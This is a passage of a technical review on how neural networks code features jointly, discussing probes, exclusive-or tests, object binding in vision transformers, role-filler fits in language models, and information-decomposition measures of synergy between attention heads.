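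The more direct test of a shared code used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. Subtracting the average representation of an English category from Italian words of the same category reduced accuracy by about 70% on average, and the effect on Greek was smaller. Some categories also overlapped with different ones in another language. For example, subtracting the average English noun reduced accuracy on Italian numerals by 48%.

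Subtracting random vectors had little effect, so not every change made the probe fail. But a category's average also includes any offset that all words share at that layer, and a random vector is unlikely to point along it. Removing the offset could make the probe less accurate or bias it toward one label, which would impair its performance on some categories but not others. A better control would subtract only the difference between the category's average and the average of all words. Starace and colleagues also chose one layer for each setting, partly because subtracting a category's own average impaired the probe most there. Their results support a partly shared code between languages at those layers, but they do not show whether sharing increases with depth.

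## Tests of whether features are coded jointly

The overlap that Starace and colleagues measured between categories can occur in an additive code. To test for joint coding, a researcher has to isolate the part of a representation that depends on the combination of features. For the four coloured shapes this takes only simple arithmetic. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Any layer's representations of the four stimuli then fit the formula

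h = m + c·u + s·v + cs·w

where m is the average of the four points, u is the colour term, v is the shape term and w is the interaction term. The product cs is +1 for the red square and the blue circle, and −1 for the other two. Solving for w gives

w = [h(red square) − h(blue square) − h(red circle) + h(blue circle)] / 4

The quantity w measures how much the effect of colour differs between squares and circles, so it is zero in an additive code. The two numbers in the grid are c and s, so the grid has no interaction term. The two numbers in the crossed grid are s and cs, so it has shape and interaction terms but no colour term.

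With more colours and shapes, a similar method subtracts from each representation the average for its colour and the average for its shape, then adds the overall average. The remainder is the interaction between colour and shape.

### What a linear probe can detect

Suppose a third layer holds the three numbers c, s and cs. The table shows which questions a linear probe can answer perfectly from each layer.

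| Layer | Numbers | Is it red? | Is it square? | Is it red and square? | Is it a red square or a blue circle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | c, s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crossed grid | s, cs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full code | c, s, cs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reading both features perfectly does not reveal an interaction, because the grid and the full code give the same scores for colour and shape. Testing for the combination "red and square" doesn't reveal one either, because on the grid c + s is 2 for the red square and 0 or −2 for the others, so a cut-off at 1 picks it out.

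The last question is an exclusive-or. On the grid, the red square and the blue circle sit at opposite corners, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four stimuli correctly. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the layer must have an interaction term. The probe can fail even when the layer has one, because the interaction can lie along the same directions as colour and shape.

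The probe has to be linear for this control to work. A quadratic probe can multiply the two coordinates, which on the grid gives cs, so it can decode the exclusive-or perfectly by creating the conjunction itself. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes the same situation in animals whose reward depended on an exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder cannot find the reward direction from cells that each respond to one cue, but a nonlinear decoder can.

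Units that respond to both colour and shape don't prove that a layer codes the two jointly. If a layer holds c + s and c − s instead of colour (c) and shape (s), both of its units respond to both features, but their values still form a grid, only rotated and enlarged. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* therefore separates cells that mix features linearly from those that mix them nonlinearly. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) write in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that features in the brain are almost always nonlinearly mixed to some degree.

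The same is probably true of artificial networks. Suppose a unit adds c and s and sets negative results to zero. Its output is (1 + c + s + cs)/2, which is 2 for the red square and 0 for the other three stimuli. This ordinary step creates an interaction term, cs, as large as the colour term. Random weights can also produce such a term, so an interaction in a trained network means little without an untrained baseline.

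### Training on red items and testing on blue ones

Cross-condition generalisation tests for an additive code rather than an interaction. A researcher trains a linear probe for shape on red items only, then tests it on blue ones. The step from circle to square is 2(v + w) for red items and 2(v − w) for blue ones, so the two steps are equal if and only if there is no interaction (w = 0). Yang and colleagues' abstraction score compares the same two directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) applies cross-condition generalisation to brain recordings and credits the method to Bernardi and colleagues (2020).

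The test also works with the features swapped. Here is what happens when a probe learns colour from squares and then has to classify circles:

| Layer | Interaction term? | Accuracy on circles |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | No | 100% |
| Line | No | 50% |
| Crossed grid | Yes | 0% |
| Grid with a third number, cs/2 | Yes | 100% |

The line is additive but fails the test. Its squares lie at 0 (red) and 1 (blue), so the probe trained on the squares puts its cut-off at 0.5. The circles lie at 2 and 3, so the probe classifies both as blue. Keeping the probe's direction and refitting only the cut-off would solve this. The parallelism score, which *Neural population geometry* (2021) discusses, would also solve it because it compares only directions.

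In the crossed grid, the colour direction reverses between squares and circles, so the probe is always wrong. Accuracy well below chance is therefore evidence of structure rather than missing information.

The last row passes the test even though a linear probe can read exclusive-or from its third number. The probe generalises because the colour term is twice as large as the interaction term. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022) works out how generalisation depends on the relative size of such terms by splitting a neural code into linear and nonlinear parts. Its predicted error rates closely matched those of decoders trained on brain data. Good generalisation shows that the additive part dominates, but the exclusive-or test is still needed to detect any interaction.

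### Colour and form in five image networks

The most direct evidence that features interact more in deeper layers comes from *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021), which studied five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. Taylor and Xu showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours with equal average brightness and saturation. Each object appeared both with its texture and as a plain silhouette.

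The study used representational similarity analysis at six to nine layers of each network to compare how the layer arranges the colours of different objects. It measured the similarity between colours by correlation, compared these similarities for every pair of objects, and averaged the results. A high average means that the layer arranges the colours similarly whatever the object.

In the first layer, the average correlation was above 0.98 in every network, which Taylor and Xu describe as near-orthogonal coding of colour and form. The correlation fell from the middle layers onwards in all five networks. It also fell with silhouettes and with simple bars at 12 orientations, so the decline does not depend on texture or on differences in the objects' size. In *Conjunctive Coding of Color and Shape in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Taylor and Xu (2019) had already found this trend in AlexNet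 using 540 objects in 36 colours.

Most of the decline requires training, since the correlation fell much less with depth in 100 copies of AlexNet and 100 of ResNet-50 with random weights. Natural pairings such as yellow bananas don't explain the effect, because a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings showed a slightly steeper decline for textured objects and about the same decline for silhouettes.

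A weak colour signal could also make the arrangements diverge, since small disturbances alter an arrangement more when the colours are close together. To check this, Taylor and Xu measured the average distance between the colours of each object. This distance generally grew with depth in AlexNet and shrank in VGG19, but the arrangements diverged in both. The untrained networks had the weakest colour signal, so under this explanation their arrangements should have been the least similar, but they were the most similar.

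These are good controls, but the measure does not isolate the interaction term. For example, changing a silhouette from red to blue alters the raw pixels inside the square in one image and inside the circle in another. If the two silhouettes don't overlap, the two changes are at right angles, and by the formula above the interaction term is as large as the colour term. But the distances between colours keep the same proportions for both shapes, so comparing those distances gives a correlation of exactly 1. "Near-orthogonal" in the early layers therefore means that the colours keep the same arrangement, which is a weaker property than an additive code.

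A fall in the correlation is more informative. In an additive code, the distance between the red and blue versions of an object is the same for every object. Taylor and Xu repeated their analysis with distances in place of correlations and found the same pattern, so the deeper layers are not additive. The study does not show how much the interaction grew, if at all. The distance between two colours of an object depends on both the interaction and the shared colour term, and the shared term may have shrunk instead. Calculating the variance of each term at every layer would distinguish these possibilities.

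### Whether the training task explains the difference

These results seem to conflict with the idea that deeper layers separate features. Taylor and Xu themselves had considered that networks might start with features intermingled and gradually make an object's identity independent of its other properties. Yang and colleagues' theory also predicts that features become more separable with depth, provided they are more separable in the targets than in the inputs.

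The training task may account for much of the conflict. The five networks had to name objects but not report colour. In Yang and colleagues' model, the result for colour depends on the ratio of the interaction term to the colour term in the targets. If the labels ignore colour, both terms are zero and the theory makes no prediction. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) makes a similar point without that model. Training a network only to identify objects does not determine what it does with other information, which it might discard or keep in a separate subspace, for example.

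Networks that have to answer many questions about the same features tend to separate them. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), linear decoders recovered the underlying variables with a median R² of 0.96 in regions left out of the decoders' training, compared with 0.97 when the training covered every region. The gap shrank as the number of tasks grew. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) shows theoretically that separate directions are an optimal solution when tasks share underlying variables.

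*Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that in 14 object classifiers, the coding of objects became less tolerant of changes, such as those in viewing conditions, from lower to higher layers, whereas in the human visual system it became more tolerant. The interactive coding of colour may therefore be one case of a wider tendency in networks that only have to label each image correctly.

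This explanation fits the evidence, but the multi-task networks differ from the image classifiers in architecture and inputs as well as tasks. A direct test would train two copies of the same image network, one to name objects and the other to name both objects and colours, and measure the interaction term at every layer. Lampinen and colleagues' image networks, which classified colour, texture and shape separately, could serve as half of that comparison.

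### Scenes with several objects

Colour and shape are enough to identify a single object, but a list of features becomes ambiguous when there are several objects. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a red apple and a green pear. A network that registers only red, green, apple and pear cannot distinguish this scene from one with a green apple and a red pear. Working out which features belong together is called binding.

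The interaction term can solve this problem. Suppose a layer represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects. On the grid, a red square and a blue circle give (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), and a blue square and a red circle give (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0), so the two scenes have the same sum. On the crossed grid, the sums are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which distinguishes the scenes. In general, the colour and shape terms cancel and the two sums differ by 4w.

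But a network can also bind features by position. If a layer has separate numbers for the colour and shape of the left and right objects, it can distinguish the scenes without any interaction between colour and shape. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) proves a related result for two offers at different positions. Without noise, a linear decoder can recover from a sum which value belongs to which position, unless the two positions use the same or exactly opposite directions.

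Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. Let F record which colours and shapes are present in a scene, O which coloured shapes are present, and Z the network's representation. Knowing O also reveals F, so the information that Z holds about O consists of its information about F plus whatever it adds once F is known. Binding information beyond features is therefore

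I(O;Z | F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

In scenes with a single object, F determines O and this quantity is always zero, so the method needs scenes with several objects. In the example with squares and circles, both scenes have the same F. If the scenes are equally likely, a representation that distinguishes them has one bit of binding information.

In the main experiment, each image contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, drawn from eight of each. Knowing O gave 39.9 bits of information on the test images and knowing F gave 7.0, leaving 32.9 bits of binding information to find. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of DINOv2-Large and compared its summary token with its spatial tokens, one for each patch.

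| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Binding information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Network with four layers | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Spatial tokens | Attention followed by a quadratic step | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The linear figure is probably too low. Huang and colleagues measured 5.7 bits about the objects with a linear probe, but subtracted 5.4 bits of feature information measured with a quadratic probe. With a linear probe, the feature information was only 2.6 bits. Using linear probes for both gives 3.1 bits, or about 9% of the maximum. Neither figure is exact, because each probe underestimates the information it measures, so the difference could be too high or too low. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes is large with either figure.

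The summary token already contained the binding information before the quadratic probe was applied. If the token had been a plain sum of additive object vectors, different pairings of colour and shape would have given the same token, and no probe could have told them apart. However, the probe may have created the conjunctions. Huang and colleagues found that a quadratic probe lost only 2.4 bits when all objects of one colour shared one set of weights and all objects of one shape shared another, which they take as strong evidence for a conjunctive code built from colour and shape.

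A code that binds by position could give the same result. Suppose two objects swap places at random, and the layer stores their colours and shapes as four numbers, c₁, s₁, c₂ and s₂, with no interaction between colour and shape. A linear probe cannot distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. The shared-weight probe can, because it can compute c₁s₁ + c₂s₂, which is 2 for the first scene and −2 for the second. The quadratic probe's success therefore does not show which kind of code the summary token uses.

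Position probably explains most of the 94.1% as well. The attention part of that probe can select the patch where an object lies, and Huang and colleagues report that it nearly always did. An additive code within each patch would then be enough to identify the object.

High binding information in a complete layer is also not a sign of consolidation because, by the data-processing inequality, the pixels already hold at least as much. Huang and colleagues took these figures only from the final layer and did not test whether the network uses the information.

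The binding measure responds to conditions that should make binding harder. In scenes of three-dimensional objects, lowering the camera so that objects hid more of each other reduced DINOv2-Large's share from 58.7% to 45.0%. These later tests added the average of the spatial tokens to the summary token. Raising the input resolution of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, increased its share on coloured shapes from 47.7% to 56.4%.

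### Patches of the same object

An earlier study by some of the same researchers provides more useful evidence about depth. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. A baseline that always answered "different" was right 72.6% of the time.

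| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer (1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE (trained to fill in missing patches) | 76.3% | 0.13 |

In most of these models, accuracy peaked before the last layer. To see what changed, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe linked patches with a similar surface. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same car or boat, and towards the last layer it increasingly grouped all the cars as one object. Li and colleagues conclude that binding emerges in the middle of the network and then fades. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single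 artificial image, and the same model's probe accuracy on real photographs peaked at 78% depth.

Quadratic probes did much better than linear ones, and Li and colleagues infer that the network represents "same object" in a quadratic form. But this result follows largely from the question being asked. Suppose an image contains two objects, and every patch carries a tag of +1 or −1 for the object it belongs to. Two patches belong to the same object when the product of their tags is +1, which is an exclusive-or across the pair. A linear probe adds a separate score for each patch, so it fails even though the tags are perfect and linearly readable. A quadratic probe succeeds because it can multiply the tags itself.

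The probes show that patches carry information that helps identify their object, but not that the network codes an object's features jointly. Li and colleagues model each patch additively, as a feature part plus a binding part. When they shuffled the binding parts among the patches at layer 18, a score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This fits the idea that the binding part is useful, but they note that the probe may not split the two parts cleanly, in which case the shuffle would also have scrambled ordinary features.

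The signal is more local than the accuracy figures suggest. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe links two patches of the same object at different distances. The results fit the curve

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the link weakens, and c is a floor that remains at long distances. For DINOv3 on a standard set of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, with λ of about 5.5 and a floor of about 0.43. Distance mattered more than the size of the object, and the decline appeared with three kinds of probe. It also appeared in CLIP. MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

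Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches usually look alike. Singal agrees but gives more weight to the floor, which seems to reflect the object's class. The probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A simple comparison of patch similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The signal therefore seems to combine local similarity with class information, neither of which links all the parts of one particular object.

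Singal's results by depth are hard to reconcile with the red-car image. If late layers group patches by class, the same-class gap should grow towards the last layer. In DINOv2, it peaked at 13.5 points at mid-depth and fell to 4.0 at the last layer. In DINOv3, it peaked at 12.5 points a quarter of the way through the network. Singal presents these figures as exploratory because they cover only four layers in each model, but they are evidence against a general rule that binding forms in the middle layers and is replaced by grouping by class in the last ones.

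### Words and their roles in a sentence

Sentences pose the same problem as scenes. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a model has to represent who does what. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether one formula can describe how it does so:

h ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + f₃⊗r₃) + b

Each f is a vector for a word, called a filler, and each r is a vector for that word's role (subject, verb or object). The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b turn the result into a vector the same size as the model's vectors.

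This code represents each word and its role jointly. It multiplies the two, so "actor" contributes one vector as a subject and a different one as an object. But it adds the contributions of the subject, verb and object, with no term for a particular pair, such as an actor seeing a chef.

Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", using 77 occupations and five verbs, and tested it on sentences left out of the fit. For the language models, they used the last layer's vector at the final full stop.

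| Model | R² | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding model) | 0.94 | 6% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding model) | 0.92 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding model) | 0.90 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language model) | 0.74 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0.71 | 29% |
| OLMo-2-13B (language model) | 0.64 | 36% |

Zhang and McCoy emphasise that the formula captures most of the variance, but the remainder, about a quarter to a third in the three language models, matters just as much for the question of joint coding. The vectors for words and roles have enough dimensions for W to give every word in every role its own contribution, so the formula can match any code that adds up separate contributions from the subject, verb and object. Only those three words vary between sentences, and they fully determine the model's vector. Apart from fitting errors, the remaining variance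 must therefore come from interactions between the words.

Those interactions may not matter much for the model's behaviour. Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula to small networks that copy or reverse a list of six numbers. For one network that reversed lists, R² was only 0.83, but its decoder still produced every list correctly from the fitted vector. In the language models, they changed the subject of a sentence by adding the difference the formula predicts. This affected the output in almost the same way as inserting activations from a real sentence with the new subject, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions.

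But both tests only require the model to recover one item at a time, which an additive code can do. A better test of whether the interactions matter would use a question whose answer depends on a pair of words, such as whether the subject and the object have the same occupation. The R² values come from the last layer, so they cannot show a trend with depth. Fitting the formula at every layer and tracking the unexplained variance would show whether words interact more in the deeper layers.

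## Measuring synergy between a network's components

To test a layer for joint coding, a researcher has to choose the features in advance and know their values for every input. Information decomposition avoids this requirement by comparing the activity of a network's own parts, such as two attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a transformer block). It estimates how much information is available only from the two parts together. The main study to apply this method to language models placed the most integrated processing in the middle layers.

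### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed splitting that information into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them (which gives two parts, one per source), and synergistic information only from both together:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

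I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₂

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ are both copies of one fair bit, Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Y is a list of two independent fair bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Disputed | Disputed |

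In the first case, the second copy adds nothing, so the full bit of information is redundant. In the second, neither source alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it, so the full bit is synergistic. These answers follow from the equations as long as no part can be negative.

The third case is disputed because there are three equations and four unknowns. Ordinary mutual information fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is zero here. A popular rule sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). This gives one bit of redundancy and therefore one bit of synergy, even though the sources are independent and Y is just the pair (X₁, X₂). Other rules give one unique bit to each source and no synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 definitions and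 finds no consensus. No definition can have all the properties researchers want, because several of them are mutually incompatible.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, gave language models 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. The models generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and at every token the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. This gave each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded experts instead of attention heads. Experts are separate feed-forward networks, and the model switches between them from token to token.

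For every pair of heads, they measured how much the two current values reveal about the two next values:

I(X₁ now, X₂ now; X₁ next, X₂ next)

An extension of the method to time series splits this quantity into 16 terms, since each of the four kinds of information can stay the same or turn into another kind by the next token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the terms, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. For each head, they averaged each term over all pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a network with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting up from the lowest, would score 70.

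Heads in the middle layers scored highest in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and so did the middle experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. The early and late layers were the most redundant. The researchers examined Pythia-1B at successive points in training to find out whether the architecture alone produces this pattern. The pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so training appears to create it, at least in that model.

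The approach comes from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a study of human brain scans in which Luppi and colleagues associated redundancy with sensory and motor processing and synergy with complex cognition.

If the result is right, integration in language models peaks partway through the network, roughly where Wu and colleagues found the most widely shared codes. In Taylor and Xu's image classifiers, by contrast, the interaction between colour and form seemed to keep growing towards the output.

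The ranking supports a weaker claim than the study's description of the middle layers as predominantly synergistic. Ranks are relative, and the researchers also rescaled each model's scores from 0 to 1, so some heads would rank highest even if redundancy exceeded synergy throughout the network. A head's score also averages over its pairs with heads in all other layers, so it does not measure how much information is integrated within one layer.

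### Disabling and retraining the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then disabled heads or experts one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They gave the damaged model text written by the intact model so that early differences could not compound. In all four models tested, the probabilities changed more than in five comparison runs that disabled units in random order. In a second test, they added noise to the most synergistic 25% of units. This reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, much more than adding noise to random units did. Adding noise to the most redundant units did the least harm.

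They also retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half (an effect size of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the spread between runs, so with five runs per group, a value of 5.0 can mean that the runs were very consistent rather than that the gain was large. When they trained the model on worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

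These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that synergy is what makes them important, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the random heads were not chosen to match their depth.

Zhang and colleagues, whose probes for abstract rules worked best in the middle layers, ranked heads in much the same way using 10 school mathematics problems. They left the first and last layers out of their removal experiment, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem of depth. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the synergistic heads first still reduced accuracy the most, and removing the redundant ones first reduced it the least.

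Their layer profiles were less uniform:

| Model | Where the most synergistic heads were |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3 4B and 14B | Early to middle layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interleaved with redundant heads across the intermediate layers |
| Gemma 3 12B | Spread broadly and noisily over the interior |

For the feed-forward parts of Qwen3 8B alone, synergy rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Zhang and colleagues count all five models as showing the same organisation because synergy never peaks in the outermost layers, a test that many different curves would pass.

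### The case for information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas (2026) defend the approach in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study. They argue that researchers call systems emergent, or more than the sum of their parts, without a common standard, so their claims cannot be compared or disputed. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers could apply this standard to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

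Riedl and Rosas address the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They reply that these measures are often useful but mix synergy with redundancy. They value the decomposition partly because it gives researchers terms to describe what a simpler test has measured, even when the full decomposition can't be computed. This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable.

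The synergistic-core study is incomplete by Riedl and Rosas's standard because it measured synergy about the heads' own next activity, not about a task outcome. This corresponds to their test of emergence capacity, which checks whether a system could support an emergent variable at all. The tests with disabled heads do concern behaviour, but they measure how important individual heads are rather than synergy about an answer.

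Riedl and Rosas also concede that theory does not determine what counts as a part, which target and time step to use, or how to define redundancy. They recommend repeating an analysis with a second, dissimilar definition of redundancy and comparing the results with those from shuffled data. They warn that, when used to rank heads, the method misses synergy among larger groups.

### Independent heads can look synergistic

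The definition of redundancy matters a great deal here because the target consists of two heads' future values, much like the disputed case in the first table. Suppose two heads are independent, and each holds one random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that it repeats at the next token, so nothing is integrated. The table uses the rule that counts the smaller amount of information as redundant, in the form Zhang and colleagues give for time series. "Either head" means information redundant between the two heads, and "either future" means information redundant across the two futures.

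| Current source | Bits about both futures | About head 1's future | About head 2's future | About either future | Only about the joint future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the first number minus the second and third, plus the fourth. Combining the rows in the same way gives the persistent synergy:

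1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits

The persistent redundancy is zero. Other terms in the decomposition are negative, which keeps the total at two bits. Two heads that never interact therefore get the profile of a highly synergistic pair. This happens because the rule compares amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same, a weakness that Liardi and colleagues describe in their review.

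This could produce an apparent core if heads in the middle layers fluctuate more independently, or more steadily, than the others. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a related, older formula for redundancy, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used the smaller-amount rule. Both formulas assign one bit of redundancy to the two independent bits in the first table. Repeating the ranking with a definition that assigns none would directly test whether the choice of formula produced the core.

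### Noise, estimators and sample size

Noise can also change the balance between synergy and redundancy. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, give an example in which the target is the average of two correlated signals plus noise. The signals each have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. Under the smaller-amount rule, the formulas for bell-shaped (Gaussian) variables give:

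| Noise variance | Total information | Redundant | Synergistic | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.12 bits | 56% |
| 10 | 0.66 bits | 0.43 bits | 0.23 bits | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.03 bits | 26% |

The signals combine in the same way in every row, yet the system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing by the total information does not fix this, as the last column shows. Liardi and colleagues instead compare each system with random systems that have the same total information.

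Ranking heads separately on synergy and redundancy would cancel the effect in this example, because both quantities fall together. It would not always do so, because in the random systems that Liardi and colleagues simulated, high redundancy became rarer as total information rose, while synergy came to dominate. Part of the peak in the middle layers could therefore reflect heads whose activity is more predictable from one token to the next. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe any comparison with systems matched for total information.

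Zhang and colleagues used a Gaussian estimator, which depends only on the correlations between the variables. Those correlations are all zero in the exclusive-or case, the textbook example of synergy, so the estimator would give a synergy of zero there. It can detect the kind of synergy in the noise table, where two signals are averaged.

Synergy is also hard to estimate from short responses. A 100-token response provides only 99 token-to-token steps, and neighbouring steps are not independent. Riedl and Rosas warn that simple estimates of mutual information from limited data are too high, which inflates the synergy estimate. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise but does not remove this bias.

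### Groups of three or more

A pairwise analysis can miss synergy completely. If Y is the exclusive-or of three independent fair bits, no two of the bits carry any information about Y, even though all three together determine it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), one of the few studies to look beyond pairs in language models, reports redundancy rather than synergy among triples of heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT. This is consistent with the pairwise studies, which also find redundancy in early layers, but the paper does not test the middle layers.

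In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that separating synergy from redundancy requires intervening on the network. Their method replaces chosen inputs or components with values drawn from other examples and records how much the prediction error changes. In the case of three bits, restoring one or two correct values leaves the average squared error at 0.5, and restoring the third reduces it to 0. Each bit reduces the error only when the other two are correct, so the method classes the reduction as synergy.

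They also applied the method to a known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Among ten heads, they found both redundant backups and synergistic pairs. Synergy here concerns the model's success at a task, which is closer to what people usually mean by integration. But ten heads have 1,024 possible combinations, and each additional head doubles that number, so testing every combination in a whole model is infeasible.

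### Synergy without joint coding

Even a perfect measurement of synergy between components would not show that the network codes two named features jointly. Suppose that one unit holds c + s and another holds s, with colour (c) and shape (s) each +1 or −1 as before. This code is additive. The first unit alone gives half a bit about colour, since half of the time its value is 0, which reveals nothing about colour. The second alone gives none, but together they give the full bit, so half a bit is synergistic under any definition that rules out negative parts.

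Joint coding can also occur without synergy between heads. A single head could write a vector with a separate direction for red squares, and reading it would not require a second head.

The synergistic-core study is further removed from features because it records only the length of each head's output vector. A head that writes different vectors of equal length for "red" and "blue" has the same recorded activity for both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification loses much of what a head encodes. Using a labelled feature as the target would tie the measurement to content but lose the method's main advantage over probes.

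## Experiments that erase or change a feature

A network can carry information it never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information affects the output. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the representation partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes. Repeating this at every layer often gives different results from probing about the role of depth, but these interventions can also mislead, in different ways from probes.

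### Networks encode what their task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The networks had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, they kept only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and compared each network with one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows probe accuracy for networks that average over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

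| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With random starting embeddings, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied in training.

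The past-tense set was probably not perfectly uniform, because the automatic labels used to build it match the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. A synthetic task from Ravichander and colleagues avoids this problem. Networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings had a "c" inserted at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller representations. Spare capacity in a layer may be enough for irrelevant information, such as the "c", to survive.

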